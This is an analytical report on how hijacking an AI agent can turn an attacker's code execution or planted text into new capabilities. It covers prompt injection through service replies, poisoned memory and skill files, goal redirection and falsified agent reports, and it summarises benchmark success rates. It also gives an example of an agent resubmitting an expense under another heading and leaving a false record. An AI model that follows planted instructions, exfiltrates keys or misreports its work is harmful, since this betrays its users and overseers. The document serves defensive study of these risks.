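# Measuring marginal risk when an AI agent converts one attacker capability into another

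## What does it mean for an AI agent to convert one attacker capability into another?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read data, call tools and act over many steps. Companies use agents to write code, answer mail and file expenses, and give them access to files, accounts and networks for that work. That access is also useful to intruders. An intruder who already has one capability on a computer, such as running a program on it, may be able to convert it into another by using the agent there. The intruder might redirect the agent's work towards their own aims, or have it give its owner a false account of what happened.

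An attacker capability is anything an attacker can do at a given point. Capability conversion is the use of one attacker capability to obtain a different one, here through an AI agent. How much a conversion matters depends on the harm it enables beyond what the attacker could have done anyway. Those who fix software flaws, those who test AI models and those who plan defences measure that extra harm in quite different ways, but they all need some understanding of what is inside an agent.

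### The parts of an agent

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* names four components of an agent: a model, a harness, tools and an environment. The model takes in and produces text. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, permissions and logs. Tools are the programs and services the model can use, such as a calendar or a command line. The environment is where the agent runs, including the files and systems it can reach. Anthropic points out that the stakes differ when the same agent runs on a laptop inside a company network rather than on a personal phone.

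A security analysis also has to consider the agent's context, credentials, memory and logs. The context is the text that the model receives at a given step. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that the agent's tools use to show other services that they act for the user. Memory carries information between steps and sometimes between sessions. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues describe it in *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) as anything from a conversation buffer to a store that the agent reads and writes over time. Logs record what happened. In a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C suggests logging the model's full input and output along with its tool calls, partly because an attacker will probably need several tries and the failed ones leave traces.

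### A harmless task, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a small job through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. A developer asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project. Before the model receives that request, the harness puts other text ahead of it: base instructions, which may come from a settings file on the developer's machine; a list of tools; a description of the sandbox, which limits the files and networks a command may touch; the developer's standing instructions, gathered from several places; and the name of the current folder.

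The model then writes either a final answer or a tool call. Here it writes a command to print the README. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop continues until the model writes a closing message, such as "I added a diagram", instead of another tool call. The product is the edited file, but the developer learns from the closing message that the work is done.

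Codex resends the whole conversation with every request, or a shorter version when the history grows too long. The model therefore works from whatever history the harness supplies and has no separate record to check it against. The sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex provides. Tools that developers connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to outside services, have to enforce their own limits.

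*AgentBouncer* (2026), which proposes a defence for coding agents, lists several ways an outsider could get in: text in the task description or in a tool's output, a tool that behaves differently from its description, malicious code already on the machine, and the project's own files and the libraries it depends on. In the diagram task, a paragraph that an outsider contributed to the README enters the context as soon as the agent reads the file. If the agent builds the project to check its work, code from every library the project uses may run. An MCP tool gives an outsider two openings, since its description enters the prompt at the start and its output enters later.

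### From text to code

Prompt injection is text placed in data an agent reads, which the agent then follows as an instruction. If the stranger's paragraph contains a sentence meant for coding agents, and the agent acts on it, the stranger has instructed the agent without having access to it.

David C explains why this is hard to fix. For years, databases had a similar flaw that let text typed into a web form run as a command. Programmers could fix it because a database engine handles commands and data differently, and software can enforce the separation. A language model only predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from all the text so far. Codex labels the items in its prompt with roles that rank how much weight each should have, and developers train models to prioritize instructions over instruction-like text in the data. These measures make an attack harder, but David C argues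 that the underlying technology still has no inherent distinction between instructions and data. A prompt therefore contains no security boundary, which is a line between levels of access that a system promises to enforce. He prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone with fewer privileges can manipulate into using its own privileges.

An attacker may gain code execution this way, meaning the ability to run commands of their choice on a machine with the rights of some account. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a test of this by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center's staff gave an agent a command line on a system standing in for the user's computer, and planted text telling the agent to download and run a program from an untrusted address. The agent frequently complied. It ran on a model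 from October 2024, so the success rates are out of date, but attackers can still use this route. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published in October 2026, describes malware on a customer's machine that attempted something similar with an instruction file left in the Downloads folder. Forever sells security products, and this is its own account. The evidence that the attack could work comes from the company's demonstrations, since the customer's case was only an attempt.

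Redirecting an agent and running code are separate capabilities, and OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, lists them separately among its risks for agents. An attacker could make an email assistant forward private messages even if it has no command line. An infected library could run on a developer's laptop while the agent there continues its assigned task, such as drawing a diagram.

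### From code to the agent

Conversion also runs the other way, and that direction is harder to judge. An attacker who already has code execution on the machine where the agent works, or on one whose output the agent reads, might still gain two capabilities from the agent. One is goal redirection, which means making the agent pursue an aim other than the one its user or operator gave it. The other is record falsification, which means making logs, transcripts, approvals or reports misstate what happened.

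Neither requires tampering with the model. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, note that an adversary can redirect an agent by altering its objective, its constraints or the state that represents its progress, which changes everything downstream even though the agent's reasoning may stay coherent. Much of this information is stored in ordinary files. *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, an entry in the American non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers changes to an agent's instructions, knowledge sources, connected tools and security settings. These changes persist across runs and affect every agent that shares the configuration. In the same catalogue, *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers altered tools, and *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers documents placed where a tool will fetch them.

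Those documents may contain false information but no instructions. An agent that reads a false test result can still pursue its user's goal and report something untrue, so record falsification does not require goal redirection, though the two can occur together. *Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts* (2026) models an attacker who alters a memory entry, a configuration file or a skill file (a stored set of instructions for some type of task) before the agent starts, leaving the user's request unchanged. In what the paper calls harness hijacking, the agent then works towards the attacker's objective while the task still appears complete, so the developer still gets the diagram and the cheerful message.

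*ElephantAgent* (2026) tests two attacks. In one, a tool's description was harmless when the user first approved it but later acquired hidden instructions to pass on internal notes. In the other, an attacker who controlled the host machine restored an earlier, genuine version of the agent's encrypted memory, which recorded which of two identically described review tools to use. The model's safety training blocked half of the trials with hidden instructions and none of the trials with old memory, probably because an out-of-date memory contains nothing for a model to refuse. If so, better resistance to prompt injection would do little against an attacker who already controls the machine.

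Attackers have tried to use malicious code to gain control of an AI agent. SecurityWeek reported in February 2026 on Sandworm_Mode, malicious code hidden in packages on NPM, a public library of JavaScript software. Once running, it added a rogue MCP server to coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor and relied on prompt injection to get data out. It is less clear why the attackers needed the agent, since code running under a developer's account can presumably read much of that data by itself. Where it can, the agent gives the attacker nothing new. MITRE's *AI Agent* suggests that attackers may want an agent as a convenient channel for sending commands to a compromised machine, because agents often have permission to run commands, reach the internet and talk to other services. The attacker may also instruct the agent to leave things out of its reports.

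A false record involves a conversion only if an agent links one attacker capability to another. This happens when altered context leads an agent to write a misleading summary and a manager approves a change because of it. Code that overwrites a log file directly uses code execution without involving an agent, so it is not a conversion.

Existing threat models need some adjustment to fit this case. AgentBouncer assumes that the harness comes from a trusted vendor and that the attacker has not modified it. That is reasonable for an attacker who starts with text, but much less so for one who starts with code and may alter the harness first. Baek and colleagues tag each threat with the part affected, the boundary crossed, the security property violated and the type of agent on which it has been tested. The tags deliberately leave out the order of events, which a description of a conversion needs.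 *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of security tests for agents, comes closer. It pairs the way a risk enters with the harm it does, and counts contaminated memory as a harm when an attacker manages to write to the memory, and as an entry when the test begins with the memory already contaminated. An attacker can therefore start one conversion with what he gained from an earlier one.

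### Whose agent is it?

In all these cases, an outsider gains the use of a victim's tools and credentials by attacking the victim's agent. Two other situations lead to similar headlines but need separate treatment.

An outsider may use a model as a tool. The attacker then controls the agent from the start and doesn't have to trick it into helping, and the victim need not own an agent at all. Shahriar and colleagues survey many such systems, built to scout networks, find flaws and exploit them. They conclude that the systems' offensive power comes more from the harness than from the model, which often refuses the same task when asked directly. The quantity of interest here is uplift, the improvement in an attacker's performance from access to an AI model.

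An agent can also overstep its task without an attacker. Anthropic gives the example of an agent filing receipts from a business trip. The expense system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, and the agent, which does not know the cap, pauses to ask whether it should look up the company's policy. An agent that guessed at the rules and resubmitted the bill under another heading would have exceeded its task and left a false record. Li and colleagues call such cases intrinsic failures and test them separately from attacks, using requests that are ambiguous, urgent or impossible to undo. These cases involve no attacker capability to convert, although the damage may look the same afterwards.

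The situations can overlap in one incident. For example, an attacker's own agent might write the text that redirects a victim's agent. An analyst would then have to account for both uplift and a conversion.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the risk with the thing being judged minus the risk in the baseline, which is the situation without it. For an agent:

$$\text{marginal risk} = R(\text{with agent}) - R(\text{baseline}), \qquad R = \sum_h P(h)\,L(h)$$

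Here $h$ runs over the possible harms, each listed once, $P(h)$ is the probability of that harm over some stated period, and $L(h)$ is the loss if it happens. Both terms of the difference have to assume the same attacker at the same starting point. If the attacker already has code execution on a laptop, the baseline must include that access too. Otherwise, the difference would include the risk of the original break-in, for which the agent may not be responsible.

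CAISI's tests show why probability and loss both belong in the sum. Its staff planted instructions for several different tasks, and an average success rate across them left out most of the useful information. Getting an agent to steal a user's largest files deserves more attention, even if it seldom works, than getting it to send a harmless email every time. Repeated attempts also succeeded more often than single ones, so $P(h)$ should cover all the attempts an attacker can make.

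The difference may be zero, or even negative if, for instance, the agent notices a strange file and alerts its user. Speed matters only if it changes one of the same two quantities. An agent that helps an intruder copy the same documents faster adds risk only if it lets the intruder finish before anyone intervenes.

Marginal risk is hard to measure because analysts can disagree about what "without the agent" means. Suppose a company installs a coding agent on a developer's laptop and stores a key to the company's cloud files there for the agent to use. Malware later gets onto the laptop. One analyst's baseline is the same laptop with the agent removed and the key left in place. The malware could have copied the key itself, so the agent adds little risk. Another analyst's baseline is the laptop before the company adopted agents, when it held no key, so this analyst counts every cloud file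 the malware reaches as risk added by the agent. They reach different answers about the same events and losses, and neither has miscalculated. The first baseline suits an engineer deciding whether a particular flaw in the agent needs fixing, while a company deciding whether to install the agent at all needs the second.

The other two situations have the same problem. For an agent that oversteps, the fair comparison is probably with the employee or script that would otherwise have filed the expenses, and both also make mistakes. For an attacker who uses a model as a tool, the baseline could be a person with a search engine or with last year's model. Each new release may add only a little risk compared with last year's model, while the risk added compared with a search engine keeps growing.

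## When does an attacker who can already run code gain nothing new?

Software companies settled on a baseline for judging flaws in their products long before AI agents existed. When outside researchers report a possible vulnerability, triage staff decide whether it is one, how severe it is and how soon to fix it. Some reports describe an attack that works only for someone who already has the access the attack is supposed to provide. Triage teams compare what the attacker could do with the flaw to what the same attacker could do without it. If the two match, they conclude that the flaw adds nothing and reject the report.

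An attacker who runs code under a developer's account can rewrite the instructions of the developer's coding agent. Under this rule, that may not count as a new capability, because the attacker's code could already do whatever the agent does.

### Three rejected reports

Raymond Chen's *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2024) describes a report about a Windows component that keeps in memory the address of a function it will call later. An attacker who changed that address could make the program run code of their choice. But the demonstration began by obtaining full rights over the target program. Anyone with those rights can already make the program run anything by simpler means, so the attacker gains no new control and crosses no security boundary.

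The researcher replied that the demonstration stood in for a real attack, in which the attacker would first find another flaw that let them write to the program's memory. Chen answered that the other flaw would then be the vulnerability. An attacker who can write anywhere in a program's memory has many addresses to choose from, and this component's address was no more dangerous to change than the others.

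Chen's 2013 post of the same title describes a bug in which creating a certain file in a particular folder makes a later operation fail, and the machine then needs a restart. Only administrators can write to that folder, and they can already shut the machine down at any time, so the attacker gains nothing new and again crosses no boundary. Chen compares this to a control room where someone with clearance could trip the circuit breaker by throwing every auxiliary switch, or could just press the emergency shutdown button. Microsoft still meant to fix the bug, even though it wasn't a vulnerability.

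In another of Chen's posts, a network administrator puts an installer package in a shared folder and sets the company's computers to install it from there. The package has no digital signature, which would have revealed tampering, so an attacker who can write to the folder replaces it with a malicious one. The attacker goes from being able to write to one shared folder to running code on the company's computers, which is a large gain. Chen still rejects the report because Windows did what the administrator had set it up to do. The company has a real weakness, but it is in the company's own configuration, and Microsoft had promised nothing that would prevent it.

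The researcher then tried a variation in which the attacker replaces one of the program's files in the folder where Windows keeps installed software. By default, only administrators can write there. Chen saw three ways this could happen: the attacker is already an administrator, someone has loosened the file's permissions, or the attacker has found a way past the default permissions. Only the last would cross a boundary that Microsoft maintains, and the researcher had offered no evidence of it, so in Chen's view the researcher was assuming the vulnerability they claimed to have found.

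The installer case shows that triage teams apply two conditions. The attacker must gain access they did not already have, and that access must break a promise made by the software's maintainers.

### What Microsoft and Chrome promise

Under its *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, last revised in May 2026, Microsoft normally issues an update for a flaw only if the flaw violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough to justify the update. If a flaw fails either condition, Microsoft normally leaves it for a later version of Windows.

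Microsoft names ten boundaries. One separates users, so that no user can read or tamper with another's data without authorization. Another separates running programs, but it only keeps out programs that lack authorization. In Chen's memory case, the attacker already had full rights over the other program and so did not cross this boundary. By default, a component that Microsoft has not named is not a boundary. Microsoft also says explicitly that no boundary separates administrators from the kernel, the core of the operating system, because administrators control a device's security and can switch off its protections. In a July 2026 post, Chen applies this to a report that an attacker could disable two security features by editing Windows settings that only an administrator can edit. He compares the report to calling a door lock insecure because it opens from the inside.

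These promises can change while the attacker's gain stays much the same. User Account Control (UAC) is the Windows feature that asks for consent before a program makes system-wide changes. Microsoft classes it as defence in depth, meaning it helps but carries no guarantee, and by default does not issue security updates for ways around it. A newer feature, Administrator Protection, is meant to create the secure boundary that UAC lacked, according to Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero (2026). Project Zero also says that a public tool lists 81 techniques for bypassing UAC to gain administrator rights, and that malware regularly uses known ones.

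Microsoft describes Administrator Protection, which uses a hidden, separate account for administrative work, as a "new security boundary". Project Zero's researcher found nine ways around it, all since fixed. Another bypass is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42829* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 7.8 out of 10. An attacker who bypasses UAC and one who bypasses Administrator Protection both gain administrator rights they weren't meant to have, but Microsoft counts only the second bypass as a vulnerability. A rejected report may therefore mean only that the attacker crossed no boundary Microsoft had promised to defend, which doesn't show that the attacker gained nothing.

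Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ*, from the open-source project behind the browser, similarly does not treat attacks as vulnerabilities if the attacker has logged in as the user or can run software with the user's rights. Such an attacker can replace program files, change configuration files and read all the user's data, and Chrome's developers argue that no application can defend against that. They apply the same rule to infected machines, even when the attacker is remote. However, they may accept it as a vulnerability if an attacker can use part of Chrome to gain higher rights on the machine.

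Under Chromium's policy on browser extensions, whether an attack counts as a security bug depends heavily on the access the attacker already has. If malicious software already running outside the browser loads a harmful extension into it, Chromium treats that as out of scope. A way to add the same extension without direct access to the user's profile can be a security bug, even though the browser ends up in the same state.

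Chromium's developers have extended this reasoning to the browser's AI features. If a web page influences a feature to display a link that would leak information when followed, they do not count this as a vulnerability, because web pages can already supply links, so the feature adds no new way to attack. They may count a prompt injection that makes the feature take unintended actions or leak information, since a page could not necessarily have done that without the feature.

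### How CVSS scores the difference

Once a triage team accepts a flaw, it usually rates the flaw's severity from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, a non-profit that supports security incident teams, specifies the current version, version 4, in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023). The US government's National Vulnerability Database has adopted this version.

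CVSS records the attacker's starting access in its Privileges Required metric. An analyst chooses None, Low or High, where Low means roughly the rights of an ordinary user and High means something like an administrator's. Other things being equal, a flaw that requires no privileges scores highest. The metric doesn't cover how the attacker obtained the privileges, so CVSS takes the earlier break-in as given, much as the triage rule does.

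Other metrics measure harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, which roughly means secrets exposed, data altered and services interrupted. FIRST tells analysts to count only an increase in access or other negative outcomes. If an attacker needs read access to some data to exploit a flaw, and exploiting it also gives them write access, the analyst records harm to integrity but not to confidentiality.

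The score can overstate marginal harm because it doesn't fully subtract the access an attacker started with. If an attacker can already see some restricted information and a flaw exposes the rest, FIRST instructs analysts to record a complete loss of confidentiality. Starting access therefore determines whether a kind of harm counts at all, but doesn't reduce the amount recorded once it does.

Version 4 also separates harm to the vulnerable system, which contains the flaw, from harm to subsequent systems, which are other systems the flaw affects. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) gives the example of a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one. If a flaw lets someone inside the virtual machine delete files on the real computer, the real computer is a subsequent system. A flaw in a simple PDF reader that exposes other files on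 the same computer harms no subsequent system, because the reader has no security domain of its own. By the same reasoning, an agent that runs under a developer's account with all of that account's permissions would usually belong to the same system as the developer's files. If the agent can reach a cloud service that has its own rules about who may do what, that service would be a subsequent system.

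The value of a gain also depends on what the attacker can do with it, so a flaw is not always worth more to an attacker who starts with less access. The guide compares two flaws that each reveal an administrator's password. FIRST counts only a loss of confidentiality when the attacker is remote and has no known place to enter the password. An attacker who already has an ordinary account on the machine can log in again as the administrator, so FIRST also counts harm to integrity and availability.

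An analyst may also score a chain of flaws. In the guide's example, one flaw lets a remote attacker run code as an ordinary user, and a second gives full control to an attacker who has an ordinary account. The combined score uses the access required for the first flaw and the harm done by the second. An analyst who scored only the second flaw would be assuming that the attacker was already on the machine.

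FIRST says that the base score, the one software makers usually publish, describes severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. It leaves out how likely an attack is, and therefore most of what $P(h)$ contributes to marginal risk. Organizations can bring the score closer to a measure of risk by adding information about known attacks and their own systems, but even the adjusted scores don't measure risk itself.

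### Why triage teams keep the rule

Triage takes time even when the answer looks obvious, which leaves less time for flaws that let someone in. Chen's 2010 post under the same title describes a report in which a program already running an attacker's code used a Windows function to run that code. Microsoft's security team took five days to close the report because they had to check all supported versions of Windows in case the confused description concealed a real flaw. Reports of this type are so common that when Chen wrote up the one about administrators changing settings sixteen years later, he didn't realize he had already covered the same case. Chromium's developers now also receive long AI-generated reports, some of which repeat old issues or describe no specific flaw, and they have banned accounts for sending several poor ones.

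If an attacker must already be able to run code to exploit a flaw, fixing that flaw would often achieve little. Malware running under a developer's account can normally edit the settings file from which Codex may take its base instructions. It can also alter code the developer is about to publish, copy keys from the developer's folders, change logs stored under the account, or replace the agent with a doctored copy. If OpenAI protected only the settings file, the attacker would use another of these routes, and the developer might feel safer without being safer. It makes more sense to fix whatever let the malware onto the machine. I think this is a strong reason to dismiss many reports about agents in which the only novelty is that the altered file contains instructions for a model.

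### Equal rights and equal power

The argument assumes that two programs with equal operating-system rights have equal power, though triage teams seldom state this. What a program may do depends mostly on the account it runs under, so malware running under the same account as an agent seems able to do anything the agent can.

An attacker who can already run code often gains nothing new, but software makers have deliberately created exceptions. Google (2024) introduced App-Bound Encryption for Chrome on Windows, starting with cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. Its stated target is malware that steals credentials. Previously, any program running as the user could read the cookies. Chrome can now encrypt them in a form tied to its own identity, and a service with higher privileges checks which application is making the request before it decrypts anything. As a result,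 Chrome and malware can run under the same account and have different powers. This is consistent with the position of Chromium's developers, who deny only that they can guarantee protection on an infected machine.

In its May 2026 revision, Microsoft added a promise that an attacker with administrator rights cannot export certain specially protected keys in readable form. An attacker who managed to do so would gain something new, despite starting with almost complete control of the machine.

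FIRST makes a different kind of exception, for accountability. Its user guide gives the example of a system with several administrators and no adequate logs. One administrator lets an outsider in, and afterwards nobody can tell which one did it. That administrator never exceeded their own privileges, but FIRST still counts harm to integrity because they can deny what they did. It reaches the same conclusion when an attacker impersonates another user with identical rights, even though comparing the two users' permissions would show no gain.

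An agent could have extra power for similar reasons, for instance if a remote service or a manager accepts something from it that they would reject from an unknown program. Whether it does depends on the particular agent and can't be determined from the name of the account it runs under.

### Before and after

Chen sets out a more careful method in a February 2026 post in the series. A researcher had complained that a command-line program disclosed information because it would open any file the user named. Chen first identifies the attacker and the victim, then checks whether the attack gave the attacker anything. Here the person running the program is also the one whose file it reads, and Windows still checks that this person may open the file, so nobody learns anything they weren't entitled to know. One of Chen's readers pointed out that the conclusion would change if the program were a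 server taking file names from strangers over a network, since the person asking and the owner of the files would then be different people.

The same comparison can be written with two sets. Let $H_0$ contain everything the attacker can do from the starting position without the reported flaw, including things they have not yet tried. Let $H_1$ contain everything they can do from that position with it. The gain is whatever appears only in the later set:

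$$G = H_1 \setminus H_0$$

If $G$ is empty, the attacker has gained no new capability. Otherwise, a triage team still has to decide whether the gain breaks a promise, but someone estimating marginal risk should count the gain either way, as in the case of the company with the writable installer folder.

Suppose malware running under a developer's account on a laptop rewrites the instructions of a coding agent there. The agent then edits the developer's files, runs commands and uses any keys it finds for the attacker, but the malware could already do all of this, so $G$ is empty. Now suppose the malware runs only on a separate server that tests the developer's code, and the agent on the laptop reads the results. If an instruction planted in those results leads the agent to run a command, the attacker can run code on the laptop, and $G$ contains everything the attacker can newly reach from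 there. Even for malware that starts on the laptop, $G$ would not be empty if the agent could use a key that the operating system withholds from other programs.

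## What does redirecting an agent add to running code?

An attacker who redirects an agent could gain five things that running code might not provide: access to systems where the attacker has no code, use of the agent's credentials and standing approvals, persistence, skilled labour, and people's trust in what the agent produces. Each can add a lot or nothing, depending on where the attacker's code runs and under which account.

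If $H_0$ contains everything an attacker could do without the agent, it includes things that would take weeks. An agent that cuts those weeks to an hour leaves $G$ empty but may still make harm more likely. Each gain should therefore be compared with what the attacker's code could achieve with similar time and effort.

### Reaching other machines

Redirecting an agent extends an attacker's reach when the attacker's code runs on one machine and the agent works on another, but not when both are on the same machine with the same access.

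*Cross-Boundary Adversarial Runtime Injection* (CARI; Fu, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested this situation. Several developers share a software project, each responsible for one part. The attacker controls one live component, such as a test service, and decides what it reports. Another developer's coding agent calls the service during its normal work, reads an error message that contains the attacker's instructions, and acts on them. The attacker cannot run anything on that developer's machine, change the agent's model, tools or files, or force the agent to call the service.

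The researchers built the same small to-do-list application in Python, Go, Java and Rust. The attacker controlled the backend, which stores data and answers requests, and an agent working for someone else had to fix a failing test that ran against it. The ten attacks ranged from reading the machine's network address to sending away a login key. An attack succeeded only if the agent completed the action, such as delivering a dummy key to a dummy server.

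The team ran each attack 15 times in each programming language with each of five models: GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-coder and Codestral-2508. All five used the same research harness. The attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials, or 94.8%. They worked least often on GPT-5.4-mini (86.3%) and most often on Gemini 2.5 Flash (99.0%), and the language made almost no difference.

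Commercial products resisted the attacks better than the research harness did. On the Python version, the attacks succeeded in 61.3% of trials against Codex running GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 84.7% for the same model in the harness. Against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5, they succeeded in 58.7% of trials, compared with 98.0% in the harness. Both products revealed the network address and deleted the agent's saved history in every trial, but neither ever loosened file permissions or added the attacker's login key. Rewording three of the attacks that the products had mostly resisted raised success rates to between 33% and 73%, so some of that resistance depended on wording.

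The attacker's starting position also had a large effect. Fu and colleagues placed the same instructions in a project document, in a log, and in the live service's reply to the agent, and told the agent to look at all three.

| Where the instructions appeared | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Project document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Log | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Live reply from the service | 93.3% | 97.8% |

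An attacker who controls a running service is therefore much better placed than one who can only plant a document. The service can also keep sending instructions and can reach several victims. In one test, a single malicious backend served ten agents from different developers and compromised between 8.5 and 9.9 of them on average, depending on the model. In another, a malicious backend kept agents retrying a failed check 100 times, which increased their token use about 2,000-fold. However, the research harness set no limit on steps, and a product that did would cap the extra token use.

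A general warning about unsafe messages in the agent's instructions helped little. Attacks still succeeded in 94.7% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% with GPT-5.4-mini. An explicit list of restricted actions cut those rates to 6.0% and 11.3%, but the agents then completed only 60.7% and 20.7% of comparable legitimate requests.

CARI comes closer than most attack studies to measuring marginal risk because it includes a baseline. Without the agent, the attacker has no way to act on the other developer's machine, so nearly all of the success rate looks like a gain from redirecting the agent. But the real gain may be smaller. A developer working without an agent would read the same error message and might follow it, and the researchers did not test people. In some projects, the test code also runs on the developer's own machine, so whoever controls that code can already run code there, and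 redirecting the agent adds little.

The rates may not carry over to real projects either, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. The application was small, nobody could approve or refuse individual actions during a trial, and the models are older or smaller than the best now on sale.

### Credentials and standing approvals

Redirecting an agent helps an attacker when the agent's tools can use a credential that the attacker cannot. If the attacker's malware can already copy the agent's key, using that key through the agent adds nothing.

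Two flaws in Dialogflow CX, Google's platform for building customer service chatbots, let people with editing rights use the platform's credentials without having to trick a model. *CVE-2025-12952 Detail*, an entry in the National Vulnerability Database, describes how someone allowed to edit a chatbot's connections to outside services could have those connections use the platform's own access token. That person could then manage resources across the project, despite starting with rights over only one chatbot. The security company Tenable reported a similar flaw in June 2025, which Google has fixed. It let someone who could edit a chatbot's tools use them to call cloud services that the person had no permission to call directly.

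A flaw that is valuable to one attacker can be useless to another who already has more access. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes an attack on an automated version of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The attack began with text in a public issue, a report that anyone can file on the code-sharing site GitHub, and ended with Editor access to a Google cloud project. That is a large gain for someone who could only write text. But the attack relied partly on a leaked credentials file, which code already running on the same machine could presumably have read without the agent's help.

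It is also easy to attribute a theft to an agent that may have had no part in it. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* covers an unauthorized release of Cline, a coding agent. A security researcher had found that any GitHub user could redirect the AI system that sorted Cline's issues, and that this could expose the tokens used to publish new versions. Nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker behind the release obtained a token.

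A standing approval is advance permission for an agent to take certain actions without asking. Malware running under the same account does not go through the agent's harness, so it gains nothing from these approvals. They matter more in a case like CARI, where the attacker can act only through the agent. In the tests, the default settings of both commercial products allowed the attacker's actions without a person's approval.

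The news site Everything-PR claims that compromising a developer's workstation now gives an attacker lasting access to every online service the agent uses. That seems too broad, because malware that can copy the developer's login tokens doesn't need an agent to use them, and the access lasts only as long as the services accept those tokens. The agent adds access when it has a connection that the malware cannot copy or use directly.

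### Persistence

Persistence means keeping access after the original entry point is closed. Malware running with a developer's rights can often be set to restart whenever the developer logs in, so changing an agent's memory on the same machine may add very little. Changing the memory adds more if the memory outlasts the malware or reaches people the malware cannot.

Cisco found a way to alter Claude Code's memory files using code that ran when a developer installed a software package. The version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of those files into its system prompt, the instructions the model receives before any request. The attacker could already run code during installation and could probably have set up ordinary persistence then. Still, a developer who later removed the package might not think to check the agent's memory.

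According to Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), an interview with Cisco researcher Idan Habler, one altered memory could spread across sessions, users and subagents, which are agents that the main agent starts for part of its work. Spreading to another user would be a real gain for an attacker over running code once on one laptop. The article describes this flaw as fixed.

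OWASP argues in *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* that an attacker who reaches an agent's memory influences its future reasoning as well as its next response. How much this helps the attacker depends on whether the agent follows what it finds there. Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) tested this in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, using files such as CLAUDE.md, which a coding agent loads from a project's folder at the start of every session.

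The attacker in this study wanted code that passed its tests but contained a security weakness. The attacker could place one memory file in the project, for instance through a proposed code change, but could not alter the developer's request, the model or the rest of the project. The file presented removing safety checks as good engineering.

The researchers tested two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenCode with Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They used 36 programming tasks in C and C++, covering 12 types of weakness. Each agent attempted each task without a memory file, with a mildly worded one, and with a forceful one. They then checked whether an input known to crash the original faulty code still exposed the weakness.

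The six changes in the share of secure results ranged from −8 to +6 percentage points, and four were improvements. Another comparison covered 204 pairs of results, each pair from the same agent on the same task with and without a malicious file. In 30 pairs, only one result was secure, and in half of those it was the one with the file, as expected by chance.

Such files could still be harmful, because the study could have missed a fairly large effect. Each agent attempted each task only once per condition, and the researchers say that a difference of fewer than six of the 36 tasks, or about 17 percentage points, could be due to chance. The results may differ so much from CARI's because getting an agent to take one harmful action is much easier than steadily lowering the quality of its code, but the two studies also used different models and tasks.

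Santos de Moura and colleagues follow good practice by comparing matched runs of the same agent with and without the malicious memory file, which measures what the file adds. But an attacker who can already edit the project's source code could insert a weakness there directly and may gain nothing from the file. An attacker who must get a change past a reviewer might gain something if the reviewer checks code more carefully than written guidance.

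### Which attacks do agents resist?

Two benchmarks compare several types of attack delivered through skills, which are stored task instructions. *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) collected 263 risky skills from public marketplaces. Of these, 139 were plainly malicious and 124 were risky only in some contexts, such as when the user had not authorized an action. It paired each skill with a harmless task and tested 15 combinations of model and harness.

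The researchers assumed that the attacker had already got the skill onto the user's machine. The user's request usually told the agent to use the skill. Some skills contained code as well as instructions. The table gives average results for each type of attack.

| Type of attack | Agent took the unsafe action | Agent warned the user |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining new credentials or rights | 50.0% | 31.6% |
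| Changing how the agent makes decisions | 49.7% | 19.0% |
| Collecting sensitive data | 34.6% | 57.0% |
| Changing outside systems | 32.8% | 54.5% |
| Making changes that persist | 25.0% | 62.8% |
| Sending data to an outsider | 18.5% | 70.1% |
| Loading or running extra code | 15.8% | 66.2% |

Agents resisted sending data out better than they resisted persistence or changes to their own decision rules. They were worse at refusing to collect sensitive data, and resisted that no better than persistence.

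Some of the difference may also come from the mix of skills. Skills that sent data out were especially common among the plainly malicious ones, which agents resisted better overall. Agents collected sensitive data 12.8% of the time when a plainly malicious skill told them to, compared with 54.8% when collecting it looked like part of the job.

*MMSkillRisk* (2026) starts with a more limited attacker, who controls a skill's written instructions and teaching images but not its scripts. Its benchmark runs 108 cases on nine combinations of model and harness. Instructions hidden in images succeeded in 43.1% of cases, compared with 26.7% for the same instructions in plain text. The success rate for images ranged from 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code to 81.5% for GPT-5.6-sol in Codex.

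In all four combinations of model and harness with results by attack type, persistence and tampering with the agent's work products had relatively high success rates, while data theft succeeded less often. GPT-5.6-sol in Codex carried out every persistence and tampering attack but only 67% of the data theft attacks. Success also varied by harness, with persistence attacks on Kimi-K3 succeeding 67% of the time in Codex and 33% in Claude Code.

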